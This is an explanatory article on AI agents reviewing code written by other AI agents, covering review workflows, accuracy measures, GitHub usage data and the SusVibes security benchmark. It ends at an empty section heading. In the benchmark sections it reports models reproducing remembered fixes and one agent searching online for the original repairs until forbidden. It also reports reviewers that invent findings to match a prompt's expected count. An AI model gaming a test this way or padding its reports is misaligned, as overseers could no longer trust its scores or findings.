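# AI agents as reviewers of AI-written code: security, performance and accessibility checks, and cross-checking between models

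## What AI review of AI-written code involves

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes into use. More and more often the author is a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in repeated steps towards a goal, and sometimes the reviewer is a coding agent too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written changes on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 8.8% of them had at least one review by an AI product. How far anyone can rely on such a review depends on how many faults it finds, how much good code it rejects, and whether another reviewer would have noticed anything different.

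### From request to merge

UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a lecture from September 2026, works through an example of a small code change. A programmer tells an agent that cache entries leak between tenants and asks it to fix the cache key. A cache stores recent results so the program doesn't have to compute them again, and tenants are separate customers sharing one service. If the cache key, the label a result is stored under, is only a user number, user 7 at one company may receive data about user 7 at another. The agent edits one file, adds a test and runs the project's tests, which all pass. It then reports that the fix is correct.

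A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called a harness, gives the model tools and instructions, runs the commands it issues and returns the results to it in a loop. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A measured result applies only to a model in a particular harness, because the same model can find more or fewer faults in a different one.

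The agent then submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that can be reviewed before anyone merges it into the project. The main part of a pull request is the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. On GitHub, a good deal of checking happens before a person looks at the pull request. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) says that the company's own agent, Copilot, runs the project's tests and its linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code), scans for security flaws and for passwords left in the code, and gets an AI review. Copilot tries to fix any problems found before it requests review. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced the same security scans for agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

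In the lecture's example, the reviewer is a different model from the author. It gets a frozen copy of the diff and can read the project but not edit it. It returns three numbered findings. The most serious, which blocks acceptance, is that two tenants with the same user number still collide. In the other two, the reviewer requests a test for that collision and clearer documentation. The author agent must answer each finding once. It agrees to change the key but disputes the request for a test, pointing to one that creates user 7 under two tenants and fails against the old key. The reviewer checks that claim in the next round. If a blocking finding is still in dispute after a fixed number of rounds, a person settles it.

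Commercial reviewers mostly do not use debate between agents. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a later step filters out false alarms before comments are posted. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a reviewer that reads the diff and posts an ordinary GitHub review limited to serious issues.

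A person still has to decide whether to merge AI-written code. Anthropic's reviewer never blocks a merge, and GitHub requires a human to review and merge what its coding agent writes and does not let the person who gave the agent the task approve the result. This is starting to change. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new setting, off by default, that counts the AI reviewer's approval towards the number a project requires.

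### Reading the code and running it

In static review, the reviewer reads the code without running it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied static review alone in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, where the reviewer saw a programming problem and a draft solution but could not run anything. Execution-based validation means running the code to test whether a suspected fault occurs. The workflow in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) uses both methods. One agent inspects the diff, and another runs the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no harm) and collects logs.

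Reading code can reveal a problem with an input that nobody has tried. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication. The AI reviewer flagged it before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. This is one example, chosen by the company that sells the reviewer. A problem found only by reading is still a suspicion until a run reproduces it.

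A run that fails to reproduce a bug is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the Firefox browser that let two parts of the program access the same data at the same time. The memory checker reported no error in a recorded run that went through the affected code, but comparing the source with the later fix revealed the missing safeguard.

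### Three kinds of fault that tests can miss

A security reviewer looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do something its owners meant to prevent. Yang and colleagues expect a report to explain what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition it violates.

A performance regression occurs when new code takes more time or memory than the old version to do the same work. To detect one, the reviewer needs both versions and a realistic workload to compare them on. It also needs a threshold for how large a difference counts, because running times vary between runs even when the code hasn't changed.

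In an accessibility check, the reviewer looks for barriers that keep disabled people from using a page. Examples include a button that responds only to a mouse and an image with no description for a screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud to blind users. Reviewers usually check against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard, whose criteria include a minimum contrast between text and background.

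A change can pass every test and still have security, performance and accessibility problems. For example, an agent might add a page where customers download their invoices. The test passes after signing in as a customer with three invoices, clicking the download icon beside one of them and confirming that the right file arrives. But the server never checks that an invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The page also sends the database a separate query for every invoice, so a customer with 5,000 invoices would wait a long time, a delay too small to notice with three. The download icon has no text label and can't be reached by keyboard, but the test script still finds it by an internal name that users never see.

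The test is correct, but it compares only one result with one expectation. Exposing these faults would require testing with a second customer, a large account and a user without a mouse. When the same agent wrote both the code and the test, a situation it overlooked in the code may well be missing from the test too.

### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer agent examines 100 changes. Twenty contain one fault each and 80 are correct. The reviewer rejects 22 of them, with these results:

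| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct changes | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Recall is the share of known faults that the reviewer finds, here 14 of 20, or 70%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 14 of 22, or about 64%. The eight correct changes it rejected are false rejections, 10% of all correct changes. The six faulty changes it accepted are false acceptances, 30% of all faulty changes.

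F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. Rejecting all 100 changes would give 100% recall and 20% precision, for an F1 of 33%, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a team that guards medical records may care far more about recall.

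Precision also depends on how much of the code is faulty. If only ten of 100 changes are faulty, the same reviewer finds seven of those ten and wrongly rejects nine of the other 90, so its precision drops from 64% to 44%. A precision figure from a test set full of planted faults is therefore a poor guide to the reviewer's precision in everyday work.

Real measurements are messier than the table, partly because someone has to decide what counts as finding a fault. Yang and colleagues give credit only for explaining the root cause, so a warning on the right line for the wrong reason counts as a miss. They report recall but not precision, because a finding that matches no known vulnerability might be a real one that nobody has listed yet. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This means precision is above 99% only if engineers mark every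 incorrect finding, and the figure doesn't account for faults the reviewer missed. Anthropic also warns users that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some, even when the work is sound.

False rejections do more harm when the reviewer rewrites the code instead of commenting on it, because it may replace a working program with a broken one. Xiang and colleagues count such cases as regressions, the general term for faults or slowdowns that a change introduces into working code.

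### Who reviews: same session, fresh session or another model

The simplest review is to ask the agent that just wrote the code whether it missed anything. In this same-session review, the model's input includes the whole conversation, with its reasons for every choice, and agreement is "the easy continuation", as UT Austin puts it in another lecture. A fresh-session review uses the same model in a new session without that conversation. The reviewer gets the diff and perhaps some criteria, but no explanation of why the change is right. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer. The choice of model is separate from the choice of what to show it. A second model that receives the author's full transcript also receives the author's diagnosis and may simply follow it.

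*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had the same model review each piece under four conditions. A fresh session that saw only the finished piece reached an F1 of 28.6%. A second review in the original session, with the first review still in view, scored 21.7%, which was statistically significantly lower. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a fresh session that also saw the original request scored 23.8%. Neither was clearly different from the 28.6% result.

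So the experiment supports taking a second look in a new session rather than in the old one, but it does not establish that a new session beats a single look in the old one. An earlier version of the paper reported that advantage, but it disappeared after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified and averaged over the rest. Because the errors were planted, the experiment tests whether the earlier conversation interferes with the review, and is weaker evidence on whether a model overlooks mistakes it makes itself.

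### What two reviewers catch together

Call the recall of two reviewers rA and rB. If their errors are independent, so that one reviewer's missing a fault tells nothing about whether the other will miss it, the share of faults that at least one of them finds is

rA + rB − rA·rB

The subtraction removes the faults that both reviewers find, which the sum counts twice. If each reviewer has 70% recall, their combined recall is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 0.91. Out of 100 faults, reviewer A finds 70, and reviewer B finds 70% of the remaining 30, or 21 more.

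The 21 depends on how much B's findings overlap with A's. If B still finds 70 faults, but 60 of them are among the 70 that A found, B adds only ten and the pair reaches 80%. If B finds exactly the same faults as A, it adds nothing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, express the overlap as a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With pA and pB for the chance that each reviewer misses a fault, the chance that both miss it is pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB)). For two reviewers with 70% recall this becomes 0.09 + 0.21ρ:

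| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Chance that B misses a fault A missed | Faults the pair finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 85.75% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 80.5% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% | 75.25% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers don't influence each other, because some faults are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved this in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If half the faults are hard, and a reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, its recall is 70%. Two runs that are independent on any given fault will both miss 0.25% of the easy faults and about 30% of the hard ones. Together they find just under 85% of all faults, not the 91% predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates of 30%. For repeated use of one method, this independence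 formula is always too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find.

Two different methods can do better than that, and even better than they would if their errors were independent. If the bugs that are hard for A are easy for B, and vice versa, each still has 70% recall but the pair finds just over 97%. This is the theoretical case for mixing models, or for combining static review with execution. Whether current models differ in this way has to be tested, and one early result is discouraging. The three best agents that Yang and colleagues tested found 89.8% of the vulnerabilities between them, whereas independent errors would have given about 98.7%.

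A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct changes, and either one can stop a merge, together they reject 19%. Among the 80 correct changes in the earlier example, that is about 15 instead of eight. A team could instead reject a change only when both reviewers object. This would reduce false rejections to 1%, but the pair would catch only 49% of the faults, fewer than either reviewer catches alone.

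## How often AI agents review AI-written code on GitHub

AI reviews of agent-written code on public GitHub usually come from the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found AI reviews on 248,641 agent-written pull requests. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269 (4,773 had both kinds of review). If a model tends to miss the same problems in review that it missed while writing, same-product review adds less than review by a different product.

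### Recognising an AI author

GitHub has no field that records whether an AI wrote a change, and many agents work through the account of the person who started them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb therefore looked for signatures of AI agents. Some are text that an agent leaves in the pull request, such as the line listing Claude Code as co-author. Others are accounts that only a vendor controls, such as the one used by CodeRabbit, a commercial product that reviews code but does not write it.

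The study started with 4.56 million candidate pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It excluded 38% of them, nearly always because the only sign of an AI agent was the name of the branch (the separate line of work that holds a proposed change), and anyone can name a branch "codex/fix-login". The 8.8% figure is based on the remaining 2.83 million.

This strictness means the counts can be treated as minimums, but the percentage is less certain. If every dropped candidate was agent-written and none had an AI review, the share would be 5.4% instead of 8.8%. Counting any AI reviews that lack a recognisable signature would raise the share.

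### Which products review which

| Author | Pull requests with a review by the same product | Pull requests with a review by a different product |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 |
| Google Jules | 0 | 478 |

Copilot and Codex account for 98% of the same-product reviews. Many of these reviews are probably automatic, since GitHub runs an AI review as one of the checks on its own agent's work. Codex is the only author with large numbers in both columns. The most common cross-product pair is Copilot reviewing Codex's code, which accounts for 18,114 of the 47,259 author–reviewer pairs (a pull request with two outside reviewers counts as two pairs). Google's Gemini Code Assist reviewed 8,995 Codex pull requests, and CodeRabbit reviewed 5,270.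 Codex reviewed 4,772 pull requests by Copilot.

AI agents rarely reviewed AI-written pull requests at the start of 2025. In the first quarter, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted 40 pull requests reviewed by the same product that wrote them and 57 reviewed by a different product. By the third quarter, the counts were 57,080 and 25,492. Many of the agents only appeared in early 2025, so the growth rate mostly reflects a start near zero. The fourth-quarter counts are incomplete because the archive lags behind events.

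In the 45,269 cross-product cases, the author and reviewer were different products but not necessarily different models. A product is a harness with one or more models inside it, and the public record rarely shows which model ran. Copilot, for example, uses models from several developers, including OpenAI, so the same model could be on both sides when it reviews code by Codex. A product may also write code with one model and review it with another, so a same-product review can involve two models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also treat Jules and Gemini Code Assist as different products, although Google runs both. The product labels don't show whether the reviewer started in a fresh session or could see the conversation in which the code was written.

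### What the reviewers post

Three of the four products with enough data to compare left more comments per pull request on their own code than on other products' code. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products, Devin averaged 1.80 and 1.09, and Amazon Q averaged 8.08 and 4.94. Codex averaged about 0.9 for both.

The gap in comment counts does not show that products review their own work more strictly. Most of it comes from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, while the rest look much alike in both groups. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not match the groups by size of change, programming language or project, and a product's own pull requests may simply be larger. More comments also don't mean a better review. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that as bots post more comments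 on a pull request, the average quality of those comments falls.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared the types of comment that a single reviewer, CodeRabbit, left on code by different agents. CodeRabbit labels most of its comments by type, and they counted the labels on 35,248 of them. Suggestions to restructure working code made up 35.0% of the labelled comments on Claude Code's code and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. Potential bugs made up 42.0% for Claude Code and 49.0% for Copilot. Overall, the association between the agent that wrote the code and the type of comment was weak (0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association), and it may come from differences in the work people give each agent.

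CodeRabbit assigned these labels itself, and nobody checked whether a "potential issue" was a real bug or whether a pull request without comments had no bugs. Measuring precision or recall requires knowing where the bugs are, which the GitHub record doesn't show. The study therefore measures the amount of reviewing but not its accuracy.

The reviews arrive quickly. Where the timestamps were complete, the median cross-product review began 1.2 minutes after the pull request opened, and the median same-product review began after 4.7 minutes. The difference seems to come mainly from Copilot, which is slower than most and accounts for most of the same-product group. People take far longer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that pull requests by Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, the longest of the five agents studied.

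Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects for *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*. In two of the three patterns of AI adoption they identified, reviews started by an AI agent led to quicker decisions than human-only reviews, but review quality was no better. They judged quality by warning signs in the process, such as a very large change or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot that reviews every pull request automatically triggers the second sign, so the quality result is weak evidence about how good the comments are.

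### Whether a person looks as well

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews, so a person may also have reviewed any of the 248,641 pull requests in their dataset. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers both human and AI reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, all from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks).

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
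|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| Agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

So people left a visible trace on 15.9%. Agents reviewed 34.7%, about four times the share Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found. One sample was limited to better-known projects while the other was spread across public GitHub, and the two teams identified agents differently. Neither percentage describes agent-written code in general.

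The 15.9% is less alarming than it looks, because in projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took a visible part in similar shares of each (30.1% and 30.8%). But among reviewed pull requests, 25.2% of the human-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 8.1% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of the comments people left on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written code.

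A missing record is poor evidence that nobody reviewed a change, because a maintainer can read it, decide it is fine and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed because their data could not distinguish them from changes nobody had checked. Some of the most useful checks also happen outside GitHub. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that respondents gave higher priority to running code on their own machines and inspecting its tests when an AI had written it. Neither check necessarily leaves a record on GitHub. These are self-reports, however, and some of the changes merged without comment were surely never reviewed. Recorded reviews can also lack substance, since Duma and colleagues' category of human review includes comments that say only "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

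When a programmer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, the programmer is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but has reviewed their own work if the agent counts as a tool. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the average project in its sample, the person who invoked the agent was the only human reviewer on 40.1% of merged agent-written pull requests, and somebody else took part in 25.4%. For human-written pull requests, somebody other than the author took part in 48.0%. Independent review is therefore much more common for agent-written code than for human-written code if the agent counts as the author (65.5%), and much rarer if it counts as a tool (25.4%).

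Human review of agent-written code has also become more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. Duma and colleagues' 61.4% figure probably belongs to the early period, when people merged much agent output unchecked. They used the AIDev dataset, and Kraishan's sample from the same dataset ends in July 2025.

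Agarwal and colleagues contrast this trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which reviewers approved more agent-written code over time and commented less on it. Both findings could be true if more changes get a review but each review has fewer comments.

### How often developers act on AI comments

GitHub lets a reviewer propose replacement lines that the author can apply directly. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, traced such suggestions in 300 projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit to the same line was closer to the suggested code than to the original and remained in the merged version. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 suggestions by AI agents and 56.5% of 25,673 suggestions by people.

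The gap is large, though the 16.6% understates the effect of AI comments. Zhong and colleagues examined a sample of 383 suggestions that developers had not adopted. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the comment was still useful. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or addressed a problem the project already handled.

AI reviewers began 155,397 conversations, nearly all about human-written code. Only 928 were about agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. Of the 928, 30.9% led to a related code change before any person joined in, compared with 24.5% of the conversations about human-written code. This evidence is limited, but it gives no sign that comments on agent-written code are ignored more often.

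Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4%, passed 7.3% on to colleagues for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years of data.

Of the rejected review comments, 42% were valid but conflicted with what the developer wanted. One developer, asked to add error handling, replied that they didn't plan to have any while the code was a prototype. Another 43% of the rejected comments were false alarms. In one, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads successive pages of results, and the developer explained that the server decides whether there is a next page.

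Lin and colleagues counted 7,570 false alarms, which is 24% of the comments that drew a reply but 2.3% of all 332,693 comments CodeRabbit posted in these projects. Neither percentage gives the true rate, because over 90% of the comments drew no reply, and a developer may fix what a good comment points out or ignore a bad one without replying. Anthropic's figure of less than 1% for its own reviewer has the same weakness.

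*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written pull requests that had comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that had comments only from bots, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that had comments only from people. The bots included security scanners as well as general AI reviewers. Poor bot comments may have contributed to the difference, but maintainers may also spend their time on the changes they already mean to merge and leave the others to the bots.

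## Security flaws in agent-written code, and whether the author agent can prevent them: the SusVibes benchmark

Public GitHub data don't show where the flaws are, so the SusVibes benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring) starts from flaws that people have already found and repaired. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which was first released in December 2025 and tests "vibe coding", in which someone describes a feature in ordinary language and accepts the agent's code with little checking. The agent that most often produced working code did so in 57.0% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8%.

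### How the tasks are made

Each SusVibes task starts from a change that repaired a vulnerability in an open-source Python project. Zhao and colleagues take the version just before the repair, in which the affected feature works but has the flaw. One agent deletes the feature, and a second, told not to mention security, writes a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue. A third compares the request with the repaired code line by line. If the repaired code does something the request doesn't call for, the first agent deletes a larger piece and the process repeats. The agent under test then receives the request and the project with the feature missing.

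Two sets of tests score the agent's work. The functional tests were already in the project, while the security tests come from the developers who made the repair. Zhao and colleagues check each task by running both sets on three versions of the project. Both sets must fail when the feature is missing. The flawed version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both.

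These steps reduced about 20,000 records of past repairs to 200. Five software engineers then read the security tests, because a test written for one repair may reject a different repair that is just as safe. After they rewrote the tests that were too narrow, 186 tasks remained in the revised benchmark. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average feature takes 175 lines.

One task comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The missing feature checks a typed password against the stored one. Some accounts have no usable password, so the obvious code rejects the attempt immediately. But a proper password check is deliberately slow, and Django takes just as long to reject usernames that don't exist. An immediate rejection therefore reveals that the account exists. The repaired version does the slow calculation anyway and ignores the result.

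Claude Sonnet 4, running in the open-source harness SWE-agent, wrote the quick version. That code rejects everyone it should reject, so it passes the functional tests. A test can catch the flaw only by checking how the code reaches its result.

### Working code and secure code

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent produced the most working solutions, 106 out of 186. Only 22 of those also passed the security tests, so about four in five working solutions had the flaw. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the highest share of tasks with a solution that was both working and secure, at 12.9%. Every combination was instructed to follow security best practices.

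Models that were better at writing working code did not always write more secure code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the fewest working solutions in every harness, but on the tasks that all four models got working, its solutions were secure most often (30.4%, against 18.3% for Claude Sonnet 4). Secure solutions were rarer when a feature required changes to several files. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a secure solution in 15.4% of the tasks that needed changes to one file and in 3.0% of those that needed changes to more than two.

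These results don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks where the original human version worked but had the security flaw being tested, so the developers who wrote those versions would score 100% for function and 0% for security. The 11.8% is also a poor estimate of how often agent-written code in general is safe, because most programming doesn't involve a mistake that someone is known to have made before. A solution that passes may still contain other flaws, because the security tests, 3.5 per task on average, check for only one historical flaw.

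### Telling the author what to look for

To see whether the agent could do better with more than a general reminder, Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger instructions on Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In one, the agent first read a list of every type of flaw in the benchmark, taken from the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue, and picked the types most relevant to its task. In the other, the instructions named the correct flaw type.

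| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Pick the likely flaw types first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Correct flaw type given | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The gains are only five and six extra secure solutions, so some of them may be due to chance. The agent also produced 13 fewer working solutions when it picked the risks first. It failed to produce working code for some tasks that it had solved securely with the plain reminder, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the agent focusing on security and neglecting what the feature was supposed to do.

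The agent picked an average of 7.2 types of security risk per task, although nearly every task has only one. Among the solutions that worked but were insecure, its picks covered 56% of the correct types. In many cases, then, the agent named the right kind of flaw before it started and still wrote code with that flaw.

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) offers a likely reason, which is that an agent can put a lot of effort into security and still miss the flaw that the hidden tests look for. The study examined 166 working solutions to SusVibes tasks by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It recorded whether the agent had planned for a security problem, written a protection or run a security test, and whether that effort concerned the flaw being tested. When it did, the solution was more likely to be secure, with correlations of 0.29 for planning, 0.47 for writing a protection and 0.20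 for testing. But when security tests of any kind were counted, the correlation was −0.19. These are only correlations, and a harder task might lead to both more testing and more failures. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the labelling of its own work.

Wang and colleagues found the same difference when they gave hints at four levels of detail on two other sets of tasks. Naming the type of flaw barely helped, but the most detailed hints, which included specific inputs that would trigger the flaw and the correct response to them, helped considerably more. A programmer can't easily supply such hints. GPT-5.6 Sol could see the security tests when it wrote them, and a programmer who knew that much about the flaw would hardly need the agent to find it.

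They instead trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to plan for flaws and write security tests as well as code. Two of the three trained versions produced secure solutions to 13.3% and 13.6% of SusVibes tasks, and each produced working solutions to 41.8%. The version that learned from the detailed hints, but was tested without them, transferred best. On 78 tasks involving types of flaw absent from its training, its secure solutions rose from 7.7% to 19.2% and its working solutions from 20.5% to 38.5%. The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 38% to 50%, so more than half the gain in secure solutions came from getting more features to work.

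### Newer scores and remembered repairs

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, runs a public leaderboard on an extended 200-task version of SusVibes. Scores there have risen quickly during 2026:

| Date | Harness and model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
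| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| November 2026 | Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% |

The February and April scores are from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the September scores are from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026). The latest scores are from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. SecPass and FuncPass are the benchmark's names for the secure and working scores.

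The November drop in working solutions probably has little to do with skill. The original repairs are public, and a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for signs that an agent copied a repair from memory, the project's history or the web, and counts those solutions as failures. It rejected 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because it judged that the model had remembered the repair. The adjusted score can be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks unaided, or too high if the check misses copied solutions.

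Excluding remembered repairs takes Claude Opus 5 out of first place. By Compagna's figures, its security score falls from 46.4% to 32.4%, while Fable 5.1's falls from 41.3% to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues had a related problem with their agent, which often searched online for the original repairs until they forbade it.

The same model's security score also varies considerably with the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent scored 11.8% in Zhao and colleagues' revised paper and 7.8% on the leaderboard. Endor Labs measured 29% for the earlier Fable 5 in the Cursor harness and 19.0% in Claude Code.

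Still, some of the improvement is real, and one of Fable 5.1's solutions shows how an author agent can prevent a flaw. The task involved the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The old code served the log as an ordinary file, which anyone on the network could open. Before writing anything, the agent read the file-serving code and noticed that it skips the login check. The agent then put the log behind a page that requires a login. Compagna found no sign that the agent had remembered or looked up the fix.

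Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that fewer than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were secure (67 of 156). The functional tests don't show which 67 are secure, so someone has to check all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, Haynes estimates that this would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for running the agent. The half-hour figure is an assumption from a company that sells a review product, but the estimate explains the interest in having a separate agent look for the flaws.

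### Other tasks and other scanners

Veracode, which sells security testing, reports a much lower failure rate. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. Of the 11 models new to the report, GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on Endor Labs' leaderboard in April. However, Veracode's 80 tasks are short, while SusVibes requires whole features inside large projects and gives no credit for secure code that doesn't work.

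The overall pass rate also depends on which flaws are tested. According to Veracode, the test covers four types, including cross-site scripting, in which a website lets text from a stranger run as code in other people's browsers. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of only 15% for that type. If the four types carry equal weight, the other three must average about 70%, and leaving out cross-site scripting would raise the overall pass rate by 14 points without any model improving.

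Veracode says its average has hardly moved since testing began, while SusVibes scores have climbed steeply. Both can be true because Veracode averages over a broad range of models, while the top rows of the SusVibes leaderboard show only the strongest. In *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, Fadilpašić (2026) described progress as slow and reported in October that Claude and GPT-6 led the newer results.

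Neither test compares agents with people. In September 2026, Kraishan made that comparison by searching the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that suggest eight types of flaw. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, and no type was reliably more common in agent code. Passwords and keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Commands that run text as code, which is dangerous if a stranger can supply the text, appeared in 0.2% of agent pull requests and 0.8% of human ones.

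This is decent evidence against the idea that agents are generally careless, though the products differed. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but its pull requests were several times larger than any other group's. People may also give agents simpler jobs, and the agents in the sample are from mid-2025 or earlier.

The bigger limitation is that a pattern search finds only flaws that are visible as text, such as a password in the code. It can't find a missing safeguard, such as the slow calculation missing in Django or the ownership check missing from an invoice page. SusVibes has many flaws of this kind, so agents could well be better than people at avoiding the obvious mistakes and still leave out safeguards most of the time. Pattern searches can also report flaws that don't exist. An early version of Kraishan's search mistook ordinary import statements for unsafe file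 paths, which inflated that category about 150-fold before it was corrected.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used the same collection of agent-written pull requests and got a far higher figure. They selected 675 security-related pull requests and ran Semgrep, a widely used scanner, on each project before and after the change. They found that 15.4% of the changes added at least one warning. Over a third of the warnings concerned inefficient search patterns, which can freeze a program when given certain text. Kraishan's search didn't include that type. The samples also differ, since security-related changes tend to touch sensitive code. The study had no human group for comparison.

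When the scanner is an AI agent, the wording of the prompt can determine the result. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini write three short office scripts each, and asked Claude Code to review all nine. They concluded that every script had exploitable vulnerabilities and that the three products were about equally risky. But the prompt had limited Claude Code to five problems per script, and it reported exactly five for each, 45 in total.

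## Agents that test a suspected vulnerability before reporting it: Firefox and Codex Security

Requiring an AI reviewer to demonstrate each flaw by running the code before reporting it can reduce false alarms. Mozilla has published a detailed account of doing this on a large scale for its Firefox browser, including one release in April 2026 that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by a single model. OpenAI sells a similar process as Codex Security.

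### Early trials and the first 22 vulnerabilities

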